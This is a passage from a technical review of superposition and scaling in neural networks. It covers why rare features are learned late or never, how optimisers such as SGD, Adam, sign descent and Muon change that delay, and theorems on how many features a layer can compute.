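The result is also a problem for strong superposition. In networks this shallow, the vocabulary matrix holds much of the parameter count, and by my rough count N grows between m and $m^{1.7}$. A 1/m law would then give a parameter exponent between 0.6 and 1, which fits the simplest text but not real text. The quanta model could explain the result if richer text needs skills with a flatter frequency curve, but someone would have to measure that curve first.

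### Observations that would separate the accounts

The test proposed earlier for weak and strong superposition was to train models on artificial text with different values of α. It would also work here if the text were made from known skills. At α = 1.1, the quanta model predicts a parameter exponent of 0.1, while strong superposition predicts about 0.4 for models shaped like Chinchilla's. The predictions coincide at α = 1.4, so the test has to include lower values of α. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for future work, in which the skew of their random walks would vary continuously.

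Plotting the loss on the same text against skill frequency for several model sizes would distinguish the quanta model from strong superposition. As a quanta network grows, its loss should fall only on skills near the limit of what it can learn, and stay the same on common skills it already has. Under strong superposition, a wider layer reduces interference for common and rare features alike, so the loss should fall at every frequency.

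Another option is to keep the number of parameters fixed and change the network's shape. In the quanta model, only the number of parameters matters, so a narrow, deep network should do as well as a wide, shallow one. If interference contributes to the loss, halving the width should double its contribution. The shapes would have to be extreme, because in Liu and Gore's formula the benefit of added depth nearly cancels the harm from reduced width over the ordinary range of shapes.

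## Are rare features left out for good, or only learned late?

Rare features can be learned late or left out for good. Under plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn a feature grows as 1/p, so a network with plenty of room for a rare feature can still lack it when training stops. This delay depends heavily on the optimiser, and perhaps on whether features overlap. But small language models have failed to learn rare facts even after seeing each one thousands of times, while larger models learned them.

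### Why learning time grows as 1/p

As in a sparse autoencoder, the average gradient for learning a feature is proportional to its frequency, because only inputs on which it is active contribute. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the consequence with a loss of $\sum_i p_i w_i^2/2$, where $w_i$ is the distance of feature i's only parameter from its best value. After t steps of gradient descent with step size η,

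$$w_i(t) = (1 - \eta p_i)^t \, w_i(0)$$

A larger step size would speed up learning of the rare features, but if it is far above $1/p_1$, the most frequent feature's parameter overshoots further at every step. Suppose the most frequent feature is active on half of all inputs and the step size η is $1/p_1$. The network learns that feature in one step. The Welsh feature is active on one input in 2,000, so its parameter moves a thousandth of the remaining distance to its target at each step and needs about 4,600 steps to get within 1%.

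This example gives both features the same importance. An importance weight $I_i$ in the loss would also multiply the gradient, so learning speed would depend on $p_i I_i$. With the importances used earlier (10 for Welsh and 0.01 for quotation marks), the network would learn the two features equally fast.

Michaud and colleagues use the same reasoning to predict how the quanta model's loss falls during training. If the first quantum takes T steps and learning time is proportional to 1/p, the n-th takes $Tn^{\alpha}$ steps. After S steps, the network has learned $n = (S/T)^{1/\alpha}$ quanta, so the reducible loss falls with the same exponent as it does with data:

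$$L \propto S^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

At α = 1.4 and T = 100, the tenth quantum takes about 2,500 steps to learn and the hundredth about 63,000. With ten times as much training, the network learns about five times as many quanta, and its reducible loss falls by 48%. At any point in training, the network has learned the most frequent quanta and lacks the rest, as it would if it had too few parameters to learn them all.

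On the sparse parity task, learning time grew as $p^{-0.81}$, more slowly than the 1/p law predicts. A subtask 1,000 times rarer took about 270 times as long. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. The slower growth in learning time explains only part of that gap, since it would raise the prediction to about 0.35. The 1/p law is for gradient descent, but these networks were trained with Adam.

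### Superposition that more training removes

In Bal's networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, slow learning could easily be mistaken for a lack of dimensions. Some features still overlapped after 1,500 steps, but after 8,000 the overlaps were gone and the loss was close to zero. These false signs of superposition were more common when features were rarer, affecting about 8% of features at p = 0.05 and 82% at p = 0.01.

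All the features in a given network were equally rare. With unequal frequencies, 1,500 steps might have been enough for the common features but too few for the rare ones. The network would then have looked like one in which common features have their own dimensions and rare ones share, as the capacity theory predicts for narrow layers. Making features rarer while keeping the number of steps fixed also reduces the number of training examples that contain each feature.

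A safer rule is to set the length of training by the rarest feature, but the number of inputs needed soon becomes very large. In the earlier example of a million features under Zipf's law, it would take 1.4 billion inputs for the rarest feature to appear 1,000 times.

### How the optimiser changes the delay

Sign descent is a simplified form of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. If each feature has its own parameter, sign descent removes the effect of frequency, because multiplying a gradient by $p_i$ does not change its sign.

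Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens to be predicted into ten groups by frequency, each making up about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten. The same gap appeared in image classifiers with some classes made much rarer than others. It also appeared in smaller models trained on the whole dataset at every step, so the randomness of small batches is not the main cause. These experiments tested rare outputs, which are not necessarily rare internal features, but the same argument about gradients applies.

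Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated the delay for a linear model that predicts each token from the one before. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law with α = 1, the number of steps needed to reduce the removable error to a fraction ε grows with vocabulary size d as $d^{1-\varepsilon}$ for gradient descent and $\sqrt{d}$ for sign descent. For 32,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, their formulas give roughly 5,700 steps for gradient descent and 210 for sign descent.

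Above α = 1, the ranking reverses for very large vocabularies, because gradient descent's step count stops growing with d. But the reversal matters little in practice when α is close to 1. At α = 1.1, gradient descent would need tens of billions of steps to reach the same accuracy with an unlimited vocabulary.

### Skills that wait their turn

In most networks, each parameter serves many features, and sign descent no longer treats those features equally. *Physics of Skill Learning* studies this with its Geometry model, in which each skill is a direction in parameter space. The experiment gave a model with 1,000 parameters two skills at right angles and lowered the second skill's frequency, p. With stochastic gradient descent, the time to learn the second skill grew roughly as 1/p. With sign descent, it levelled off at twice the time for the first skill, however rare the second was. The time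 with Adam fell between the two.

Under sign descent, the frequent skill has the larger gradient and so determines the sign of almost every parameter's update. The rare skill hardly improves until the network has learned the frequent one, and then it improves at full speed.

The Domino model extends this to a long list of skills. The network learns one skill at a time, and each takes the same number of steps, so the time to reach the n-th skill is proportional to n. The reducible loss then falls as $S^{-(\alpha-1)}$.

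| α | Time to learn the 100th skill, relative to the first: quanta | Same: Domino | Exponent of loss in time: quanta | Same: Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 158 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 | 631 | 100 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

For α near 1, the two exponents are almost the same, so it would be hard to distinguish the models using a loss curve. The learning times of individual skills would be more informative.

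The Domino model assumes that each skill is much more frequent than the next. This is false for most of a Zipf distribution, where the thousandth skill is only 0.1% more frequent than the one after it. In the Geometry model's simulations, skills were learned strictly one at a time only for steep frequency curves and the first few skills. On sparse parity, networks trained with the best Adam settings tended to have time exponents between those predicted by the Domino and quanta models. One advantage of the Domino model over the quanta model is that it predicts equal exponents for parameters and training time, and Chinchilla's exponents for parameters and data are nearly equal.

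The Geometry model also shows rare skills being left out for good. With ten parameters and up to 100 skills, the skills' directions could no longer all be at right angles. Some skills never improved, and some ended up worse than random guessing because learning the frequent skills moved the parameters in the wrong direction for them.

### Missing despite enough room

A poorly suited optimiser can prevent a rare item from being learned even when there is room for it. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear memory with as many dimensions as facts, so no facts have to share a dimension. Under gradient descent without label noise, the loss on a fact with frequency p is proportional to 1/(pt) after t steps, so every fact is eventually learned. Sign descent can fail if the facts' directions do not line up with individual parameters. Frequent facts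 then determine most of the signs, so the updates for rare facts may point the wrong way. The loss can then oscillate at a high level, and more steps at the same step size would not reduce it.

Muon, a newer optimiser, avoids this by adjusting the update to each weight matrix as a whole, so that the matrix changes equally in each independent direction. In the same memory model, it learns common and rare facts at nearly the same rate. With noisy labels and power-law frequencies, the reducible loss falls at least as fast as $1/S^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, if the step size suits the length of training. Under gradient descent, the loss falls no faster than about $S^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, the quanta model's rate.

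*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Muon and Adam optimisers on a task that required knowledge of common and rare facts. Both did well on the common facts, but Muon did better on the rare ones. Since the optimiser was the difference, a lack of width is a poor explanation for why Adam didn't learn the rare facts that Muon did.

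They also trained a language model with 160 million parameters for 10,000 steps. Its validation loss was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and attention's value and output matrices achieved nearly the whole gain, with a loss of 3.59. Earlier research suggests that these parts store facts, which fits the explanation. But the loss is an average over all the validation text, so it does not show that the gain came from rare facts.

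### Does superposition speed up rare features?

The memory model of Li and colleagues has no superposition. Chen and colleagues compared training with and without superposition by having a "student" network imitate a fixed "teacher". The input has 1,024 features with frequencies $p_i \propto i^{-a}$, where a is the frequency exponent (α in the convention used here). On average, one feature is active at a time. The teacher multiplies feature i by $i^{-b}$, so a feature's effect on the output declines faster with rank when b is larger. At b = 0, all features have the same effect.

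Without superposition, the student has as many dimensions as features and learns one multiplier for each. Starting near zero, each multiplier approaches the teacher's at a rate proportional to $p_i$. After time t (the number of steps times the learning rate), the student has learned the features up to a rank of about $t^{1/a}$. Those beyond it still contribute their full squared error, so

$$L \propto \sum_{i > t^{1/a}} i^{-(a+2b)} \propto t^{-(a+2b-1)/a}$$

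At b = 0, this exponent equals the quanta model's. The experiments matched the formula closely. A larger b makes the loss fall faster because the features not yet learned matter less, but it does not change when the student learns them. An importance weight in the loss, by contrast, would change the learning speed.

With superposition, the student has fewer dimensions, K. A fixed random matrix W gives each feature a direction of length 1, and the student learns a K-by-K matrix B and a bias c. Its output is

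$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T B W x + c)$$

With superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/t in the middle of training for every a and b tested and for widths of 128, 256 and 512. At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent was about 1, compared with a predicted 0.09 without superposition, so ten times as much training would cut the loss by about 90% instead of 19%. The losses on individual features also fell together, whereas the student without superposition learned the features one after another.

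Chen and colleagues attribute this to mixing. Every entry of B receives signals from both common and rare features, so progress on the common ones also helps the rare ones. In their simplified linear analysis, B approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, which amounts to learning one number for all features.

That also limits what the result shows about missing features, because the random matrix provides a direction for every feature from the start, however rare, and the student never has to discover one. In a further test at a = 1.1 and b = 0, the student also learned W, and the exponents stayed between 0.99 and 1.08. This makes the result more convincing, but training still started from random directions for all features. The teacher only rescales its inputs, and B is linear, so the experiment does not cover skills that require a new nonlinear computation, such as parity.

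The comparison is also partly confounded, because only the student with superposition had a ReLU and a bias. The linear analysis helps explain why features improve together, but not why the exponent is 1, a value that appeared only with the ReLU and bias. The speed-up is temporary, since the narrower student eventually reaches a loss that more training cannot reduce.

Results from GPT-2 small give reason to doubt that overlap alone equalises learning. The model's output layer has far more tokens than dimensions, yet stochastic gradient descent made almost no progress on rare tokens. The layer has to learn a separate vector for each token, which may be what the student model leaves out.

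### Telling the two explanations apart

The most direct test is to train a model of fixed size for much longer, then try a larger one. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, using language models trained on web text mixed with invented biographies. When 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts, even after training 16 times as long and seeing each biography about 3,000 times. In runs of normal length, accuracy on the same kind of mixture jumped from near zero to above 60% once the model was large enough.

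Larger models often learn faster too, so their success alone would not prove that the small model lacked capacity. The failure of the long run makes a lack of capacity much more likely. A 1/p delay cannot explain that failure, because the same small model did learn the biographies when they made up a larger share of the text. It learned them late when their share was above a certain level, but hardly at all when it was lower. As the share fell from 80% to 40%, the number of steps needed grew in proportion to one over the share, as the theory of slow learning predicts. Below 40% the number grew much faster, and at 25% the model needed at least 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to larger shares predicted.

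Gu and colleagues explain the threshold with a marginal-value rule like the one for capacity shares, but here facts compete with web text for capacity. If the loss on web text falls with model size as $N^{-\gamma}$, the lowest frequency worth learning should fall as $N^{-(1+\gamma)}$. In a test with biographies of unequal frequency, the measured exponent was 1.15 and the predicted exponent was 1.28. If training time were the only limit, the threshold would keep falling as training continued.

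Several changes to an experiment should have different effects under the two explanations:

| Change | If the feature is only late | If width is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train longer at the same width | it appears | it stays missing |
| Use an optimiser better suited to rare features | it appears sooner | it stays missing |
| Widen the layer, with enough training | it may still be late | it appears |
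| Raise its weight in the loss until the network learns it, then restore the weight | it stays | it fades |

The last test needs the second step because a higher weight both speeds up learning and makes the feature more worth keeping. The feature's appearance alone therefore doesn't show whether it had been left out for good or was only late. If interference had kept it out, it should fade fairly quickly, since much of the pressure against a rare feature comes from inputs on which more common features are active. The narrow networks of Guo and colleagues already provide a version of this test for equal features. The features those networks dropped had started with full-length vectors, so they were not simply late.

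A feature that stays is harder to interpret, because small networks can get stuck in a suboptimal arrangement. The experimenter should therefore also compare the network's final loss with that of an equally well-trained network that does not represent the feature. If the network that kept the feature has the higher loss, the feature survived only because training got stuck.

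## How many features can a layer compute when they are unequal?

There is no general formula yet for how many unequal features a layer can compute. Some capacity theorems require a correct answer on every permitted input, which makes frequencies irrelevant, and others give every required output equal weight. For the tasks they cover, a layer can compute many more features than it has neurons, but it can store far more than it can compute. When features differ in importance, the most important ones get their own neurons in trained networks, and the others share neurons. A network that is allowed to fail on rare outputs could need far fewer parameters than the theorems suggest.

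A layer stores a feature if a later layer can read its value back, and computes a feature if it produces a value that could not be read from its input. For example, a layer might receive one feature for Welsh text and another for rugby, and compute a third that is active only when both are. Computing the third feature takes a nonlinear step, so the number of features a layer can compute depends on its number of neurons and weights as well as on how many directions its activation space has room for.

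### Which features keep their own neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a layer of 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Each active feature had a value between −1 and 1, and feature i had importance $0.8^i$. All features in a given network had the same frequency p. Since |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons are enough for the 20 most important features. The other 80 have about 1% of the total importance.

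At p = 1 and p = 0.3, every neuron helped compute only one feature. At p = 0.1, a few neurons also responded slightly to other features. At p = 0.03, a small number of neurons each helped compute many features of low importance, while the rest stayed dedicated to one feature. More neurons became shared as p fell further, and at p = 0.001 every neuron helped compute many features. Neurons dedicated to the most important features tended to stay that way down to lower values of p than the others.

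A smaller network, which only stores its features, gives exact counts. It had ten features with importances $0.75^i$ and five ReLU neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Frequency p | Features with their own neuron | Features that share neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 in two neurons |
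| 0.15 | 2 | 5 in three neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 in four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | none | 8 in five neurons |
| 0.04 and below | none | 10 in five neurons |

In the last row, each feature activates its own pair of neurons, and five neurons have exactly ten pairs.

The absolute-value network could also reduce the error on one feature by increasing the error on another. In one arrangement, a neuron receives feature a with weight 2 and feature b with weight −1/2, and their outputs read the neuron with weights 1/2 and 2, respectively. If b is −1, b's output is correctly 1, and a's output is wrong by only 1/4. If a is 1, a's output is correct, but b's output is wrong by 4. With equal weights, each feature would cause an error of 1 in the other. A further neuron then pushes b's output below zero whenever a is positive, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. The unequal weights would suit a pair in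 which errors on a matter more.

### Equal features that a network treats unequally

A network can also treat features unequally when nothing in the data distinguishes them. The evidence comes from a dispute about a layer of 50 neurons meant to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 equally frequent features. If the layer computes ReLU exactly for 50 features and ignores the rest, its squared error is about 0.083 per active feature. Braun and colleagues had trained a network with a lower error, apparently by computing more functions than it had neurons.

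Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. A fixed random embedding and a connection that bypassed the neurons mixed small amounts of other features into each target, and the network lowered its loss by fitting this mixture. The advantage disappeared without the mixture, and also when they continued training a successful network on clean targets.

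In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained the layer on clean targets with different losses. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs. With squared error, the network computed half the features and dropped the rest. They measured how unequal the features' errors were by dividing the standard deviation of the errors by their mean. This ratio was 0.999, close to the value of exactly 1 it would have if half the errors were zero and the other half equal. When the loss raised errors to the power 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 instead, the ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046, so all 100 features had similar errors.

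In the network trained on fourth powers, features share neurons. Each feature activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature's. Dropping half the features would have made the fourth-power loss 28 times as large.

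A calculation with two features and one neuron shows why the exponent matters. Suppose one feature is active at a time, with value 1. If the features share the neuron at half strength, both outputs are 1/2, so each is off by 1/2 and the squared errors sum to 1/2. If the neuron computes one feature and drops the other, the squared error is 0 or 1 depending on which is active, and the average is also 1/2. With fourth powers instead of squares, sharing gives a total of 1/8, while dropping a feature still gives an average of 1/2.

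More elaborate sharing doesn't lower squared error either, as long as one feature is active at a time. The outputs for the 100 possible inputs form a 100-by-100 matrix, which should be the identity. Each column is a combination of the 50 neurons' output weights, so the matrix has rank at most 50, and any such matrix has a total squared error of at least 50. Dropping half the features reaches this minimum. Shi and colleagues report that the network trained on fourth powers outputs about 81% of the correct value on average. Given the same rank limit, its squared error must be at least 38% higher than if it dropped half the features.

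This argument also covers unequal features. The lowest possible loss for a layer of m neurons is then

$$L = \langle v^2 \rangle \sum_{i \,\notin\, \text{top } m} p_i I_i$$

where $\langle v^2 \rangle$ is the average square of a correct output and the sum leaves out the m features with the largest $p_i I_i$. The layer reaches this minimum by giving each of those features a neuron and dropping the rest.

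The absolute-value network could share neurons despite its squared-error loss because it applies a bias and a ReLU to each output, which can remove interference after the neurons have mixed their features. The compressed-computation layer has a linear output, so the rank limit applies to it.

Higher exponents would probably not protect rare features in skewed data. Both studies used equal frequencies, but the two-feature calculation extends to unequal ones. With fourth powers and one feature active at a time, the best shared neuron outputs each feature at a fraction

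$$s_i = \frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sqrt{p_1} + \sqrt{p_2}}$$

of its correct value. If one feature is ten times as frequent as the other, the fractions are 76% and 24%. If it is a thousand times as frequent, they are 97% and 3%, and the rare feature has practically been dropped.

The choice of loss also affects worst-case guarantees. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and calculated how many features could be active at once before some feature became impossible to recover with any linear rule and threshold. With a fourth-power loss, this limit rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks widened to 400 neurons, while with squared error it was 1.

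### Guarantees for every permitted input

Most capacity theorems concern layers that compute ANDs of features that are either 0 or 1. An AND is 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers the ANDs of all pairs of n features, with at most k active at once. Every AND must be readable to within an error ε on every permitted input.

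In their construction, each neuron connects to a random selection of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two of its inputs are. The AND of features a and b is the average output of all neurons connected to both. An error can arise if a is active, b is not, and a neuron connected to both is also connected to a third active feature. If each connection exists with probability q, this happens in a fraction of about (k − 1)q of the neurons connected to both, so q has to be small. But only about $q^2 m$ of the m neurons connect to both a and b, and the average is unreliable if there are too few. Together these conditions require a width of roughly k²/ε², times a power of the logarithm of n.

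The error in this construction depends on how many features are active, not on which ones. A guarantee that holds for every set of up to k active features holds for any feature frequencies and correlations, so the theorem does not assume equal frequencies. However, k must be at least the largest number of features active on any input, and the layer must compute pairs that never occur together in practice.

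The proved widths are also impractical. When each input has its own coordinate, the width grows as $\log^8 n$, and Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. When the inputs are in superposition, the width grows roughly as √n.

Hänni and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for deep networks, allowing them to fail on a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs. This fraction counts all inputs equally, so it can understate how often a network fails when frequencies are skewed. In the earlier Zipf example, with a million features and ten active on average, the most frequent feature is active on about 70% of inputs but belongs to only one in 100,000 of the possible sets of ten. A network could fail whenever this feature is active and still be correct on all but a tiny fraction of the sets.

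They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every AND readable to within ε. So if a probe can read an AND from a trained layer, that is weak evidence that training produced it.

### Counting the weights

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how many weights a network needs to compute a chosen list of T outputs. In one of their tasks, the outputs are an ordered list of ANDs, and the same architecture must be able to compute any such list given suitable weights. Different lists need different weights, so there must be at least as many weight settings as lists.

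T given pairs can be listed in T! orders, so specifying one order takes about $T \log_2 T$ bits. For a million outputs, $\log_2 T!$ is about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that is 1.16 million weights, or a square weight matrix for about 1,075 neurons. A network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision needs a width of at least order $\sqrt{T \log T}$ to compute T outputs. A layer of m neurons can therefore compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ outputs, although the number of features it can store grows exponentially with m.

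Adler and Shavit also built a network that nearly reaches this limit. Its width is about √T log T, its inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and it makes no errors when at most two features are active. Allowing k active features adds a factor of about $k\,2^k \log n$. With 300 active features, the $2^k$ term alone is about 10⁹⁰, so the construction is uninformative about activity on the scale found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

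| Result | Active features | Outputs required | Errors allowed | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, separate inputs | any set of up to k | all pairs | at most ε in each readout | $\log^8 n/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Hänni and colleagues, overlapping inputs | any set of up to k | all pairs | at most ε in each readout | about $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | up to 2 | any ordered list of T pairs | none | $\sqrt{T}\log T$ |
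| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | 2 | any ordered list of T pairs | on a fixed share, below half, of test inputs | $\sqrt{T \log T}$ |

The first two rows are consistent with the last. The network of Hänni and colleagues always computes the same full set of pairs, so its weights do not have to specify which pairs to compute. They also do not count the readout towards the width. If the lower bound applied, the network's roughly n²/2 pairs would require a width of about n, far more than they use. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the all-pairs task with a readout that has one weight for every combination of neuron and output, so a network can have too few neurons but still have enough weights.

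### Failing on the rare outputs

The lower bound allows errors, but it counts all test inputs equally. Each test input activates one of the listed pairs, and a network passes if it is correct on a large enough share of the inputs. In real data, some pairs would occur more often than others.

Suppose the frequencies of a million outputs follow Zipf's law and the network is allowed to be wrong on 16% of uses. The 100,000 most common outputs account for 84% of uses, so the weights only have to specify those. That takes about 2 million bits, compared with 18.5 million for all the outputs. By the same arithmetic as before, the minimum width falls from 1,075 neurons to about 350. If all outputs were equally common, the network would have to get 840,000 of them right, which would take about 16 million bits.

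These figures show how much weaker the limit becomes when rare outputs are allowed to fail. A network of 350 neurons might still be unable to do the task, because the limit is based only on the amount of information in the weights.

ANDs also vary more in frequency than the features they combine. If two features are independent, the frequency of their AND is the product of their frequencies. In the example of a million features with ten active on average, the two rarest would occur together about once in two trillion inputs. Only about 0.4% of all pairs would occur together more than once in a billion inputs, but these would account for about 86% of all joint occurrences. So if a theorem requires a layer to compute the ANDs of all 500 billion pairs, most of them occur too rarely for training to reward much. Correlations would change these numbers, since features such as Welsh text and rugby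 may well occur together more often than by chance.

### Thresholds for random inputs

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a stored vector must be for a layer to read all pairwise ANDs from it. The n features have random directions, and exactly k of them are active, with every set of k equally likely. Each AND has its own readout unit, which adds the readouts of its two features and compares the sum with a threshold. Without interference, the sum would be 2 if both features were active and at most 1 otherwise, so the obvious threshold is 3/2.

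The required width depends heavily on what counts as success. The widths below are correct to leading order when log k is much smaller than log n.

| Requirement | Threshold at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The share of wrong outputs tends to zero | much more than k | much more than k |
| Every output is right on a typical input | 8k ln n | 2k ln n |
| The expected number of wrong outputs tends to zero | 16k ln n | 4k ln n |
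| Every output is right on every input | of order k² ln n | not given |

The first requirement is very weak, because almost all ANDs are 0 on any given input. With ten of a million features active, only 45 of the 500 billion ANDs are 1, so a layer that always outputs zero is wrong on about one output in 11 billion. In one case that Li and colleagues simulated, the layer made at least one mistake on 85% of inputs, although the expected share of wrong outputs was below 10⁻²¹.

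The expected number of errors can mislead in the opposite direction. One unusually large overlap causes errors in every AND that uses the affected feature, so errors come in large groups. In another simulation, none of the 4,096 trials had errors, but the expected number of errors was about 3 × 10¹⁹ because of trials too rare to appear in the sample.

The results for all pairs hold even when some sets of features are more likely than others, provided that exactly k features are active and the directions do not depend on the inputs. The proof fixes one set of k features, and because the directions are random, it applies equally to any such set. Skew still makes success vary more from one random choice of directions to another. If one feature is active on 70% of inputs and happens to have a bad direction, most of the data is affected.

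A guarantee for every input avoids this problem, but the layer must be about k times as wide. Many average-case formulas lack such symmetry. For example, the critical width for storage comes from a network trained on equal features, and it changes when the features' frequencies differ.

The leading-order estimates also understate the width needed for realistic numbers of features. With 300 active features out of ten million, 2k ln n is about 9,700 dimensions, but the fuller formula of Li and colleagues gives about 75,000, far more than language models usually have. Language models are therefore unlikely to compute all pairwise ANDs in this way, and doing so would have little benefit when feature frequencies are skewed.

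### Stating an error for each feature

How many unequal features a layer can compute depends on how accurately it must compute each one. The same false-alarm rate affects rare features much more than common ones. The quotation-mark feature is active on half of all inputs, so if 0.1% of inputs wrongly activate it, hardly any of its activations are false. The Welsh feature is active on only one input in 2,000, so the same rate would make two thirds of its activations false.

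A reasonable standard is that false alarms should be rarer than correct activations. Consider the AND of a common feature and a rare one with frequency p, using random directions and the threshold of 3/2. Most of the danger comes from inputs on which only the common feature is active. The interference in the sum then has a variance of about 2E/m, where E is the number of active features, and it has to reach 1/2 to cause a false alarm. The probability of this is roughly $e^{-m/16E}$. Keeping it below p requires

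$$m > 16\,E \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

This has the same form as the width of 16k ln n in the table, with the frequency of the rarer input in place of 1/n. At E = 10, an AND that involves the Welsh feature needs about 1,200 dimensions. An AND whose rarer feature is active on one input in a million needs about 2,200. Making a feature 500 times rarer therefore less than doubles the width needed to compute the AND reliably. A trained network might not learn to compute it, though, since the benefit in the loss would be 500 times smaller.

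The number of active features also varies between inputs, and inputs with many active features cause most of the false alarms. If ten features are active on average and they are independent, the number roughly follows a Poisson distribution. At the width chosen for the Welsh feature, averaging the false-alarm probability over this distribution gives more than three times the value for exactly ten active features. Skew in feature frequencies does not cause this variation, and slightly reduces it when features are independent, because very common features are active on most inputs.

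Correlation between features can matter much more. Suppose a topic activates 50 features at once, but only on one input in 100. This adds only 0.5 to the average number of active features, but in a theorem that fixes a limit k on that number, k would have to be about 60 instead of 10.

### Weighted theorems that exist and ones that are missing

Some results already allow for a form of inequality. Adler and Shavit let inputs differ in how many outputs they affect, which they call feature influence. Their construction sorts the ANDs into three groups by the influence of their inputs and uses a different technique for each group. But influence differs from frequency, since a rare feature can affect many outputs.

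Li and colleagues distinguish the features that a layer reads from other activity in the same vector. All active features add to the interference, but the logarithms in the formula depend only on the features being read. We can therefore estimate what a layer saves by ignoring rare features.

In the earlier example of a million features with ten active on average, reading all pairs reliably would need about 1,370 dimensions by the fuller formula. Reading only pairs among the 1,000 most common features would still need about 840, because the other features interfere. If the vector did not store those other features, about 440 would be enough. These numbers are rough because the theorem assumes that many of the features being read are active at once. It therefore does not apply to a group of rare features of which fewer than one is active on average.

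The quadratic model gives exact capacity shares for weighted losses, but it has only one output. The rank argument for linear outputs holds for any frequencies and importances, but only when one feature is active at a time.

No frequency-weighted version of Adler and Shavit's lower bound exists yet. Such a bound would give the number of weights a network needs to keep its errors below a given share of actual uses, or to meet a separate error limit for each output. The arithmetic for Zipf's law suggests that this number depends strongly on the frequency exponent and the permitted error, but it does not prove this for networks.

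The results for random directions also have no equivalent for directions that a network has adapted to its inputs. A trained network could give common features more room and place features that rarely occur together closer to each other. Li and colleagues list as an open problem whether such directions could reduce the width from about k log n to about k with reasonable weights and margins.
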